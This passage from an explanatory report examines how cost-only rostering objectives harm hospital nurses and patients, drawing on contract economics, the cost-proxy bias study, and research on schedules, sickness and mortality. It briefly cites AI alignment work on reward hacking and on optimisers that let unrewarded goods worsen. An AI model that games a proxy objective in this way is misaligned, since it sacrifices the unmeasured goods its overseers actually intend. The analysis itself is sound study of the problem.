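B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The fraction comes from the worker's own cost of effort and is how much effort the second task loses when the first gains one unit. The employer should therefore subtract the value of the neglected work from the value of the measured work. If the tasks help each other, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger. If the unmeasured task is essential and competes for the same attention, the best contract may have no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home renovation that is worthless without care and attention to detail. The owner does best to pay a fixed price with no reward for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

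Several writers have since carried this economics over to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, compares AI designers to contract drafters who can't turn everything they intend into enforceable terms. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly.

A fixed wage works in the model because people do some unrewarded work anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point, and that teachers would teach some thinking skills without a bonus. That assumption doesn't carry over to software. If safe staffing has no weight in the objective and no constraint protects it, deleting the cost term won't make the program optimise for it.

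A fixed wage does make sense for the people who configure the software and approve its rosters. A manager whose job depends on the labour budget, like the one at Sears, has an incentive to choose settings that cut cost and to approve whatever roster results. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. In a hospital, that could mean the person responsible for the wage bill doesn't set the baseline staffing. They also find that where performance is hard to measure, employers restrict what people may do instead of paying them to do the right thing. Hard constraints restrict a roster in the same way.

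### Cost in place of medical need

The best-documented case in health care of cost being used as a proxy for something else comes from American programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Hospitals choose patients for these programmes using commercial software that scores each patient's risk. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with what happened to the patients.

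The program was good at predicting how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced that gap, even though the program never used race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that enrolling equally sick patients on equal terms would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

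They then trained new versions of the program on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost removed 84% of the bias.

This program isn't an example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because it predicted a number and didn't search for a cheap outcome. But it undercuts the assumption that a proxy is safe if it usually moves with the real goal. Cost and illness are strongly correlated, and the proxy still failed one group of patients badly. The same mistake is easy to make in staffing. If a hospital forecasts how many nurses a ward needs from the hours nurses have worked there, a ward that has been understaffed for years will appear to need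 fewer nurses than it does.

### How far the theorem applies to a ward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that things can get arbitrarily bad doesn't carry over to rostering, because it assumes that omitted goods can fall without limit. Rostering objectives do leave out things people value, but a shift can't be missing more nurses than it needs, and hard constraints set minimums for rest and cover, so the damage is bounded.

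The first theorem is still a good guide to what happens above the minimum. If the rules require 11 hours between shifts and the objective doesn't reward a twelfth, nurses should expect 11 hours whenever that saves money. Even a very low minimum can become normal under a cost objective, so a hospital should set the minimum at a level it would accept every day.

Only some omitted goods compete for resources on a ward. More nurses and longer notice usually cost money, but sharing weekends fairly among nurses on the same pay may cost nothing, in which case minimising cost favours neither a fair nor an unfair split. Some omitted goods even improve as costs fall. A nurse who works less overtime costs less and gets more sleep, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of tasks that help each other. But leaving the shift empty saves the same overtime, so a lower overtime bill doesn't by itself show whether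 anyone is better off.

Scheduling programs also don't always optimise as far as they can, and head nurses change the result. The assumption of full optimisation fits better when the hospital sets its baseline staffing, because there are only a few numbers to compare and even a spreadsheet can find the cheapest. The hospital decides whether the objective stays fixed.

The theorem measures losses relative to the ward's starting point, which may already have been bad. Human planners also cancel shifts and misjudge demand. Even the planner who rosters seven nurses cancels a shift on half of all days. To find out whether software has made an omission worse, a hospital therefore needs records of cancelled shifts, short rests and missing nurses from before it switched.

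Unlike an optimiser, a human scheduler can respond to something no formula mentions, such as a colleague who looks worn out. That is a reason to have a person review every roster, but the health-care case suggests that the review may help only a little. Doctors there saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

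## Measuring the harm to workers

To measure harm that builds up over many rosters, a hospital needs records of the shifts each person worked, any changes to them, and how late those changes were made. It also needs evidence of how such schedules affect people.

### What to record

Six measures cover most of what researchers have linked to harm. Each needs to be counted for every employee as well as for the whole ward.

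| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of notice | Days between publication of the roster and each shift | A roster published early and then rewritten |
| Short-notice changes | Shifts cancelled, added or moved after publication | Payroll lists only the shifts people worked |
| Variation in hours | (Most weekly hours − fewest) ÷ most, over four weeks | Holidays and time off that the employee wanted |
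| Short rests | Gaps of less than 11 hours between shifts | Studies use different thresholds |
| Consecutive shifts | Runs of three or more long or night shifts | Some staff ask for long runs to get longer breaks |
| Refused requests | Requests refused ÷ requests made | Staff who expect a refusal stop asking |

Someone who works 30 hours in the busiest week of the month and 20 in the quietest has a variation of 33%.

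Payroll records show start and finish times accurately, but they omit cancelled shifts and don't distinguish a night shift that a nurse asked for from one she tried to avoid. So the hospital should also keep the roster as first published and log every later change, including when it was made, who made it and whether the employee wanted it.

### Unstable hours in shops and restaurants

Much of the evidence on unstable hours comes from the Shift Project. For *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (2018; published in a journal in 2019), Schneider and Harknett surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large American retail and food companies in 2016 and 2017. They had no suitable list of such workers to sample from, so they advertised on Facebook and Instagram to people whom Facebook identified as employees of the 80 companies, and offered the chance to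 win an iPad. The advertisements appeared about five million times, and 1.2% of those appearances led to any survey data.

People who answer an advertisement may differ from people who scroll past it, so Schneider and Harknett weighted the sample to match the demographics of similar workers in a large government survey. They also ran pairs of advertisements with opposite messages, such as one about too few hours and one about overwork, and found no sign that the message affected the link between schedules and well-being.

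The survey asked workers how much notice they got of their schedule, how much their weekly hours varied, whether their schedule was regular, rotating or variable, and how much say they had in it. It also asked whether, in the past month, they had been on call, had a shift cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, or worked a "clopening" (closing the shop at night and opening it less than 11 hours later). According to the Shift Project's brief on the published study, 14% had had a shift cancelled, 26% had been on call and half had worked a clopening.

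Of the workers with a cancelled shift, 64% reported psychological distress, compared with less than half of the others. Workers with a cancelled shift were also more likely to report poor or fair sleep (82% against 72%) and to be "not too happy" (43% against 26%). These comparisons control for age, race, gender, education, marital status, children, school enrolment, hourly wage, household income, usual hours, time in the job and whether the person was a manager. Workers who faced several of the scheduling practices did worst. About 35% of those who faced few of them slept well, compared with 15% of those who faced five or more.

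Some of the practices mattered less. After statistical controls, workers whose hours varied a lot were no less happy than others. The first week of notice seems to matter most for distress. Workers with less than a week's notice were more distressed than those with more than two weeks' notice, but workers with one to two weeks' notice were not.

Schneider and Harknett also compared the effects of schedules and pay on distress. Their model predicts that ending on-call shifts would reduce distress among the affected workers by 15 percentage points, while raising pay from the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour to $11.25 would reduce it by 2 points. Conflict between work and the rest of life accounted for 76% of the link between unstable schedules and distress, and money troubles for 42%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The 76% figure is probably too high, because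 three of the four questions on conflict mention work schedules directly.

Schneider and Harknett compared different workers at one time and didn't follow anyone through a change of schedule, so their survey can't establish that unstable schedules caused the distress. Managers may give the worst shifts to people they dislike, and someone who is already struggling may miss work and lose the good shifts as a result. Comparing workers within the same company gave similar results, so the gaps aren't only due to bad employers attracting unhappy staff, but favouritism could still explain some of them. Workers also reported both their schedules and their moods, and people who feel low may remember more disruption.

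In a later study, *The Double Bind of Precarious Work*, Woods, Harknett and Schneider (2026) examined whether workers had anyone to turn to for help. Among 37,615 workers, 60% of those who faced none of five unstable scheduling practices could count on someone for a $200 loan or a place to live, against 41% of those who faced all five. The researchers had three or four surveys from each of 1,861 workers, so they could compare the same person in better and worse months. In that comparison, the link between unstable scheduling and help with loans or housing mostly disappeared. The links with having supportive co-workers and having friends or relatives to ask for advice shrank but remained. Woods and colleagues note that workers may lose people who would lend them money over a longer period than the surveys covered. Still, anyone who uses Schneider and Harknett's gaps to set penalties should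 assume that the gaps are on the high side.

### Income, debt and children

A cancelled shift can harm an hourly worker beyond the lost pay. In Schneider and Harknett's sample, 40% had incomes that varied from week to week, half said they probably or certainly couldn't find $400 in an emergency, and a fifth had used a payday lender or a pawnshop in the past year. Those figures cover the whole sample, so they don't show how much of the hardship came from scheduling. Schneider and Harknett (2019) studied that question in *Hard Times*, using data on 28,500 hourly workers, and Woods and colleagues now list economic insecurity among the well-documented consequences of unstable schedules.

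Unstable schedules also seem to harm workers' children. In *Parents' precarious work schedules and children's asthma management*, Quinn, Perez and Schneider (2026) analysed answers from 2,994 shop and restaurant workers with a child under ten. They counted four practices: on-call shifts, cancelled shifts, changed shift times, and closing shifts followed by an opening shift the next day. Children whose parents had experienced at least three were 9 percentage points more likely to have had a wheezing attack in the past year than children whose parents had experienced none. Among 448 families in which the child had asthma or wheezed, the chance of an emergency visit was 27 points higher.

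A parent who is called in to work at short notice may not be there to spot the wheezing or give the inhaler. But this study is also cross-sectional, parents reported the symptoms, and the figure for emergency visits is based on few families. The study controlled for household income but not for housing quality or air pollution, which also affect asthma. It found little link between schedules and how often children wheezed. Parents' stress and work-life conflict explained about 30% of the link between the most unstable schedules and wheezing, and no measurable part of the link with emergency visits.

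A single "instability score" in an objective could hide differences between scheduling practices. According to the Shift Project (2026), Neerchal and Schneider found that parents with unstable schedules generally had more stress and less time with their children, but that the effects depended on which aspect of the schedule was bad.

### Short rests, nights and sick leave among nurses

Research on nurses has focused more on shift patterns than on advance notice of shifts, though both can affect sleep. According to Woods and colleagues' summary, *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020), a study of more than 16,000 service workers, found that unstable schedules were more strongly linked to poor sleep than regular night work was.

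The best nurse studies use payroll or electronic roster records, which give exact working times and sick leave without relying on memory. In 2015, Mikko Härmä and colleagues published a framework for turning such records into measures of working time, and the two largest studies described here draw on it.

*Associations between adverse working hours and nurses' sickness absence* (Emmanuel, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.37 million shifts and 19,876 spells of sickness among 7,515 nurses on 95 English wards. It examined each nurse's work in the seven days before a shift or a spell of sickness. Holding total hours, earlier sickness and part-time status constant, each short rest in that week was associated with 23% higher odds of going sick, each run of three or more long or night shifts with 24% higher odds, and each switch between days and nights with 9%. About one record in 70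 marks the start of a sickness spell, so a 23% increase in the odds corresponds to a rise in the chance from roughly 1.4% to 1.8%.

When about 70% of a nurse's shifts that week were long (at least 12 hours), the odds of sickness were 68% higher than with no long shifts, but nurses who worked only long shifts had no higher odds. A full-time nurse on these wards typically worked three shifts a week, so 70% means roughly two long shifts and a shorter one. Emmanuel and colleagues suggest that a steady routine may help, or that nurses who can't cope with long shifts have already moved to other patterns. Nurses who worked only nights had 7% higher odds of sickness. In *Are long nursing shifts on hospital wards associated with sickness absence?*, an earlier study of one English hospital, Dall’Ora, Ball and colleagues (2018) found 24% higher odds when at least three quarters of the past week's shifts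 had been long.

These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Before adjustment, short rests were associated with 3% lower odds of sickness, and switches between days and nights with 6% lower odds. The adjusted figures may still be more accurate, because nurses who are well enough to work a lot also have more short rests. The estimates also depend on the definition of a short rest, which Emmanuel and colleagues set at 11.5 hours or less. The typical shift on these wards lasted 12.5 hours, so two day shifts in a row were enough to produce one. A hospital that counts only rests under 11 hours will find far fewer and can't apply the 23% to them.

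Whether nurses choose their shifts may also matter. Nurses who had worked six or more shifts in a row had much lower odds of sickness, perhaps because these runs were rare and nurses had asked for them. Finnish payroll data also suggest that a few short rests are harmless. *Health-promoting work schedules* (Vedaa, Djupedal and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which five or more short rests in 28 days were associated with more short-term sick leave than none, but three or fewer were associated with less.

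The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial, because chance determines which staff get fewer short rests between shifts. Djupedal, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Shift Schedule With Fewer Short Daily Rest Periods and Sickness Absence*, randomly assigned 66 units of a Norwegian university hospital to two groups. For six months, one group tried to remove every rest shorter than 11 hours from its schedules, while the other scheduled shifts as usual. The main analysis covered 811 health workers, mostly nurses, who worked at least 80% of full-time hours.

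| | Units that cut short rests | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Short rests per person in six months, year before | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Short rests per person in six months, during the trial | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| Sick days per person in five months, year before | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Sick days per person in five months, during the trial | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Sick leave rose by 0.6 days in the first group and by 2.8 in the second, a difference of 2.2 days. The first group avoided about seven short rests per person over those five months, so avoiding one short rest saved roughly a third of a day of sick leave.

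That figure depends on sick leave in the year before the trial, when the first group took more for reasons unrelated to it. If the two groups' sick leave would have converged anyway, a third of a day is too high. Comparing only the trial period gives a difference of 0.9 days, or about an eighth of a day for each short rest. Djupedal and colleagues got results similar to their main ones when they adjusted for earlier sick leave, which supports the higher figure. But the trial had fewer than half the planned participants and took place during the pandemic.

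Staff on the new schedules reported fewer sleep problems but had about twice the odds of finding their schedule unfavourable. They also had about 2.6 times the odds of reporting less freedom to swap shifts and worse continuity of care for patients. Working a late shift followed by an early one can allow a longer stretch of days off. A program that minimised sick leave alone could therefore produce rosters that many nurses dislike.

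### A price for predictable hours

Sick leave measures only the harm that keeps workers at home. Economists can value the rest by looking at how much pay people will give up to avoid a bad schedule.

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, estimated what different work arrangements were worth to people applying for jobs at a national call centre. They advertised the jobs in 68 metropolitan areas, according to *Putting Price Tags on Alternative Work Arrangements* (2016), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. About 7,000 applicants chose between a nine-to-five job from Monday to Friday and one with another arrangement, as Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?* explains. Mas and Pallais made their estimates by varying the difference in pay between 25 cents and $5 an hour, with the regular job sometimes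 paying more and sometimes less.

The average applicant would give up 20% of wages to avoid a schedule that the employer sets at short notice. Nearly 40% would refuse such a job even if it paid 25% more. Women, particularly those with young children, would give up more than men.

Schneider and Harknett cite the 20% as the value workers place on avoiding schedules set with only a week's notice, but that overstates it. The employer in that arrangement could also assign evening and weekend shifts, and Mas and Pallais found that workers' dislike of those hours explained most of the figure. The value of predictability alone must be well below 20%.

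To use such a figure in an objective, a hospital has to convert it from a share of wages into a price per event. Suppose a nurse earns $500 a shift and works 12 shifts in four weeks, and the hospital changes three of them at short notice. Twenty per cent of her pay is $1,200, or $400 for each changed shift. If unpredictability accounts for only a quarter of the 20%, the price falls to $100. The objective becomes

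labour cost + price × (shifts cancelled + shifts added).

On the invented ward where every call-in succeeds, rostering eight nurses was cheapest and led to 1.3 cancellations a day. Rostering seven costs $30 more and leads to 0.7 changes a day (0.5 cancellations and 0.2 call-ins). Rostering six costs $75 more than rostering seven and also leads to 0.7 changes, all of them call-ins. With the new term, the software chooses seven nurses at any price above $50 per change, including $100 and $400. It would go back to eight only if predictability were worth less than 2.5% of wages, so a rough estimate is good enough here.

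If the new term charged $400 per cancellation but left out call-ins, the software would roster only six nurses and phone people at home, because each call-in would add only the usual call-in rate to the score. A hospital that already pays extra for call-ins should check whether the extra pay is enough to compensate the nurse. If it is, adding the full price to the score would count the same harm twice.

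The 20% average comes from call-centre applicants rather than nurses, and it combines people who hardly mind with people who would never take the job. People with little money also tend to offer less to avoid the same harm. If the hospital priced each change as a share of the person's wages, the software would save money by disrupting care assistants instead of senior nurses. A flat price per change avoids this, but it still leaves out harm that parents don't foresee when they choose a job, such as a child's trip to the emergency department.

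### How much of the harm comes from software

All these studies measure how schedules affect people, whether a person or a program made the schedules. Schneider and Harknett's schedule measures don't distinguish between the two. The English data come from electronic rostering systems, but a ward manager can write a roster by hand and type it in.

The harm due to software depends on two quantities:

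(harmful events with software − harmful events without it) × harm per event.

There is a fair amount of research on harm per event, but very little on the difference in the number of events. The formula would also miss any objection workers have to being scheduled by a program when their shifts stay the same. For instance, they could mind that they can no longer explain a problem to whoever makes the roster.

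Managers could create unstable schedules without software. Schneider and Harknett cite accounts of last-minute changes in American workplaces from 2001 and 2003, before the boom that Schulte dates to the Great Recession. Short rests also arise after a roster is finished. The Norwegian units aimed to have no short rests but still had nine per person, partly because of absences and last-minute changes.

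By 2025, reviews had linked algorithmic management, the use of software to do managers' work, to heavier workloads, less control over one's work and more stress. These findings are hard to apply to a ward because many come from delivery and ride-hailing platforms, and the measures often combine scheduling with monitoring, rating and assigning tasks. Few studies follow the same workers for long. Surveys that link algorithmic management to stress also share the weakness of Schneider and Harknett's cross-sectional study, because employers who buy a lot of such software may be harder to work for in other ways.

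How managers use a tool can reverse its effect. Researchers interviewed by Harvard Kennedy School found that tracking older workers' speed lowered their job satisfaction on average, especially when employers punished slow work, but raised it when employers rewarded speed. This finding concerns monitoring, and nobody has shown the same for scheduling, though it fits Clements's point that employers choose the settings. Employers also increasingly use scheduling software to comply with laws on predictable hours, according to the Shift Project (2025), so some programs probably prevent schedule changes that a manager would have made.

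Researchers can study the software directly. *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* analyzes data on employees followed over time as if the data came from an experiment. The outcomes include control over shifts, short sleep, distress and work-life conflict. But software that lets staff help plan their shifts is very different from software that searches for the cheapest roster, so results for the first can't settle whether the second does harm.

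A hospital group could get a clearer answer by introducing its software ward by ward, in random order, and comparing the six measures on wards that have it with those on wards still waiting. The objective, staffing budget and baseline staffing would have to stay the same on both sets of wards. If the hospital group cut its budget in the same month it bought the software, it couldn't tell which change had caused the cancelled shifts.

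A single ward can use its logs to trace where short rests and cancelled shifts come from. For each one, the log should show whether it came from the program's first roster, a later run of the program or a manager's override. If the program's rosters contain five short rests a month and the nurses work twenty, a heavier penalty in the objective can remove at most five. The other fifteen come from changes managers made after the program finished, and the ward needs to find out whether they made them for convenience or because the roster left no spare staff.

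## Measuring the harm to patients

Roster records can show which shifts ran short of nurses. To measure the harm to patients, researchers link those records to hospital notes, so that they know how many nurses were on the ward on each day of a patient's stay and whether the patient survived.

### How a roster reaches a patient

Short-staffed wards harm patients mainly by delaying or missing care. Nurses check vital signs to catch patients who are getting worse, and when each nurse has more patients, they check and react later. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which the number of registered nurses, but not the number of assistants, affected how often staff failed to respond when the sickest patients deteriorated. *Temporary nurse deployments* (2025) lists falls, infections, pressure ulcers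 and medication errors among the events that earlier research has tied to poor staffing.

A ward can also have enough staff but the wrong people on shift. *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* (2024) reports that in the UK only registered staff write care plans and give medicines, while assistants can start without formal training. An extra assistant therefore can't take over a missing nurse's drug round, although a missing assistant does leave the nurses with more work. A newly qualified nurse may miss a warning sign that a senior one would catch. An agency nurse may not know the ward or its staff, and a nurse at the end of a long shift or back after a short rest may be too tired to notice warning signs.

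Admissions and discharges also matter because registered nurses must assess each new patient and plan their care. Two wards that each have 20 patients at midnight may have admitted and discharged very different numbers during the day. An objective that penalises only missing nurses does not account for any of these differences.

### Comparing a ward with itself

Early studies compared hospitals and found fewer deaths where there were more nurses. But a hospital with more nurses may also have more doctors and better equipment. The more convincing studies compare well-staffed and short-staffed days on the same ward.

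*Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) covers 197,961 admissions to 43 units of a large American academic hospital. A commercial system set a target for nursing hours on each shift, based on patients' needs. The study counted a shift as short if registered nurses worked at least eight hours less than the target, the equivalent of one nurse missing for a whole shift. About 16% of shifts were short. Each short shift a patient went through raised the estimated risk of death by 2%, or by 5% when the study counted only short shifts in the previous two days. Each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges raised the risk by an estimated 4%. Deaths at this hospital were 39% below the number expected for its patients, so the result doesn't come from a failing institution.

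*Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* (Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues, 2018) studied 138,133 patients on 32 wards of an English hospital. It compared each day's nursing hours per patient with the ward's own average. In the first five days of a stay, each day of below-average registered-nurse hours raised a patient's risk of death by 3%, and each day of below-average nursing-assistant hours raised it by 4%. Since 4.1% of patients died, a 3% increase means about one extra death for every 800 patients who spend one day on a ward with below-average registered-nurse hours.

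*Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) examined 626,313 admissions to 185 wards in four NHS trusts, and its estimate was more than double the earlier one. A day short of registered nurses raised the risk of death by 7.9%, and a day short of support staff raised it by 7.2%. Since 5.1% of patients died within 30 days, a 7.9% increase is about one extra death for every 250 patients. It isn't clear why the two studies' results differ so much. Both define a short day the same way. The later study adjusted for fewer signs of illness, but adjusting for illness made no difference to the effect of staffing in the earlier one. A hospital choosing a penalty should probably try both 3% and 8%.

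Zaranko and colleagues used a measure closer to what a roster planner controls, the share of rostered hours that staff worked. They had records for 53 wards in one NHS trust in 2017. On an average ward, one more 12-hour shift by a registered nurse cut the odds of a death on the ward that day by 9.6%, with a wide margin of error, from almost no effect to 18%. Wards had at least one death on 6.2% of days, so about 180 extra shifts would prevent one day with a death. A hospital that set a target for the share of rostered hours worked could also meet it by rostering fewer nurses.

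In 2016, a law in the Australian state of Queensland imposed minimum nurse-to-patient ratios on selected hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others, before the change and two years after it, using the records of about 489,000 patients and a staffing survey of 17,010 nurses. The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though that rise could be due to chance. Across the hospitals, having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, 7% lower odds of readmission within a week, and 3% shorter stays.

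The researchers estimated that the 27 hospitals would have had 145 more deaths without the policy (Medical Xpress, 2021). The 167 extra staff needed to reduce the workload by one patient per nurse cost about A$33 million over two years, or roughly A$228,000 for each death avoided. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$69 million.

Queensland didn't pick the hospitals at random, and other things may have improved in them at the same time. But a legal minimum doesn't change with how ill the patients are on a particular day, so the main worry about the daily comparisons doesn't apply here.

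### Sicker patients

Differences in how sick patients are can bias these estimates in either direction. Estimates will overstate the harm from understaffing if a rush of emergencies brings in sicker patients and leaves each nurse with more of them, and understate it if managers work harder to fill shifts when patients are sicker. Zaranko and colleagues expect the second bias in their own data and think the true effect of registered nurses may be larger than their estimate.

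In the 2018 study, Griffiths and colleagues found no link between staffing on a ward and how ill its patients were, judged by their diagnoses, age and first vital signs. Among the patients who died, influenza was slightly less common in those who had been through short-staffed days, so a winter outbreak doesn't explain the deaths. Adjusting for weekends, when other professions may also be short-staffed, changed the results little. Needleman and colleagues made similar adjustments but couldn't identify patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, whose deaths more nurses might not have prevented.

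A Japanese study gives an idea of how much illness can matter. Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues analysed 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine hospitals for *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (2026). They classed a patient as understaffed if average nursing hours during the stay fell below the ward's median for the year. Of these patients, 3.3% died, compared with 2.5% of the others, but the understaffed patients were also more likely to have arrived by ambulance (20% against 16%) or unconscious. When the researchers paired each understaffed patient with a similar patient who was not understaffed, the gap shrank by more than half, to 3.1% against 2.8%. Pairing can only allow for differences that the hospitals recorded.

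Studies that don't follow wards over time can produce much larger effects. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* (2025) compared patients in eight Catalan hospitals, where the average patient got about two thirds of the nursing hours required. Those who got more than 90% had a 59% lower risk of death. Nurses may well matter more where they are so scarce, but patients who got nearly full cover probably differed from the rest in other ways too, so a figure like this is a poor basis for a penalty.

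Reviews of the wider literature also show less uniform results than the best-known papers. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals* (2023) found that seven of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to lower mortality, and the effects were typically small. *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?* (2019) found that eight of 16 studies showed no significant link between nurse staffing and deaths in hospital. Studies need very many patients to detect a small effect on a rare event, so these null results are weak evidence against studies of hundreds of thousands of admissions. Overall, short staffing probably causes some deaths, but the number is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

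Comparing a ward with its own average also misses harm from constant understaffing. If a ward is always short of staff, its average is low, and many of its days will count as well staffed. The English daily estimates measure how much worse a bad day is than a normal one, but a ward's normal staffing may already be dangerous.

### What an average hides

A ward could have 98% of its planned nursing hours for the month and still be severely understaffed on several nights. In the 2018 study, registered-nurse hours per patient on a ward typically varied from day to day by 18% of the average.

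If each missing nurse adds the same harm, a surplus on Monday makes up for a shortage on Tuesday, and a manager needs to track only the average. But this variation leads to more deaths, even when the average is fine, if the second missing nurse adds more harm than the first. The evidence is mixed. The 2018 study found a linear relationship between registered nurse staffing and deaths. Zaranko and colleagues found that the odds of a death were 9% higher when a ward was at least 12 hours short of registered nurses, 23% higher at 16 hours and 37% higher at 24. Only the increases at 16 and 24 hours were statistically significant, and the researchers see signs of a threshold once a ward lacks more than one nurse. The estimates rise at every step, though, so the apparent threshold could just be the point at which the effect became large enough to detect.

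The right penalty for understaffing depends on whether harm rises in proportion to the shortage or faster. The rostering competition adds 30 points for every missing nurse, so the penalty rises in proportion. The Yamanashi program squares its penalties, so larger shortages count disproportionately more, which fits Zaranko's figures better.

The harm from a nursing shortage may also depend on the time of day. In Japan, patients exposed to shortages during the day died more often than similar patients who weren't, but shortages in the evening and at night made no detectable difference. Nursing hours per patient varied less at night, so an effect at night would have been harder to detect. One study is not enough reason to cut night staff, but anyone who weights night and day gaps equally, as the rostering competition does, ought to test that assumption.

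The effect of skill mix is less clear. In the 2018 study, deaths rose when a ward had either fewer or more assistants than usual. One possible reason for the rise with more assistants is that registered nurses spend less time with patients when assistants do more of the hands-on care. The 2024 study found that shortages of assistants did harm, but found no sign that the proportion of registered nurses mattered once there were enough of both. Neither result supports a program that counts only total hours and so records no gap when an assistant fills a nurse's shift.

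The findings on seniority are similar. Zaranko and colleagues estimated that an extra senior nurse, such as a ward manager, reduced the odds of a death 2.2 times as much as an extra nurse in the most junior registered grade. In the 2024 study, the benefit of senior staff was small and could have been due to chance. The case for requiring an experienced nurse on each shift depends more on the work senior nurses do than on these estimates.

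None of the mortality studies above tests whether shifts longer than 12 hours are dangerous. Because wards mix long and short shifts, most of the researchers added up nursing hours. This method counts two nurses working 12 hours the same as three working eight, and the 13th hour of a shift the same as the first. One study in the 2019 review linked more overtime to lower mortality. Overtime may save lives by filling staffing gaps, but a nurse working overtime might still be less safe than a rested one. To find out, a hospital would have to record how long each nurse had already been at work when something went wrong. Until then, the best evidence for limiting long shifts is the sickness figures for nurses, and sickness among nurses also affects patients because it leaves staffing gaps.

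### Low baselines and temporary staff

A hospital can respond to varying demand by rostering few nurses and adding more on busy days, or by rostering enough for most busy days. Griffiths and colleagues' 2021 simulation, *Beyond ratios*, compares these strategies using a year of data from English hospitals.

The low plan rosters 80% of the average need measured by the Safer Nursing Care Tool over 20 days. The standard plan rosters the full average, and the high plan rosters enough staff to meet the need on 90% of days. For every shift, the program randomly selects a real day's patients for each ward and removes 3% of nurses and 4% of assistants to simulate sudden sickness. If a ward is then more than 15% short, the program looks for staff on similar wards, then among the hospital's own temporary staff (its "bank"), then at agencies. It can move or hire only whole people, for at least half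 a shift.

Saville and colleagues report in their 2020 companion study that the chance of finding someone at short notice ranged from 5% to 45%, depending on the time of day and the type of staff. These figures came from one hospital's records. Anywhere in that range, software with a cost-only objective would roster the minimum of six nurses on the invented ward.

Griffiths and colleagues estimated deaths and lengths of stay by applying results from the 2018 study to the staffing that each plan achieved. The understaffing figures below come from the companion study, which added a fourth hospital and assumed that temporary staff get less done.

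| | Low baseline | Standard | High baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the temporary staff hospitals could really find** | | | |
| Staff cost per patient per day | £118 | £133 | £140 |
| Patient shifts more than 15% short | 65% | 32% | 21% |
| Deaths compared with the standard plan | 8.3% more | – | 4.5% fewer |
| **With unlimited agency staff** | | | |
| Staff cost per patient per day | £138 | £144 | £149 |
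| Patient shifts more than 15% short | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Deaths compared with the standard plan | 1.9% more | – | 3.0% fewer |

With realistic numbers of temporary staff, the low plan leads to one more death per 361 patients than the standard plan, and the high plan leads to one fewer death per 665 patients. After subtracting the value of shorter stays, moving from the low plan to the standard plan costs £13,117 per life saved, and moving from standard to high costs £8,653.

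The supply of temporary staff affects these results more than any other staffing factor. When temporary staff are scarce, the low plan saves money because gaps go unfilled. If the supply is unlimited, the hospital pays temporary staff to fill most gaps, and the saving falls from £15 a day to £6. Borrowing from other wards hardly helps under the low plan, because other wards rarely have staff to spare. In the companion study, borrowed staff worked 0.2% of all hours under the low plan and 0.9% under the high one.

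Even the standard plan left about a third of patient shifts understaffed. A ward staffed for average need has too few nurses on roughly half of all days, even before anybody calls in sick. The program also does not correct shortages of up to 15%. Surpluses were much rarer. Under the high plan, about 10% of patient shifts had over 15% more staff than needed.

These results assume that temporary nurses are as good for patients as permanent ones. When Griffiths and colleagues allowed for extra deaths on days with many temporary staff, the low plan had 15.1% more deaths than the standard one even with unlimited hiring, though that is probably the least certain figure in the simulation. Zaranko and colleagues found a significant benefit from bank nurses but not from agency nurses, but the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The 2024 study estimated that filling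 a gap with a permanent registered nurse lowers a patient's risk of death by 7.7%, compared with 4.1% for a temporary one. The penalty for using agency staff should therefore be smaller than the penalty for leaving a gap unfilled.

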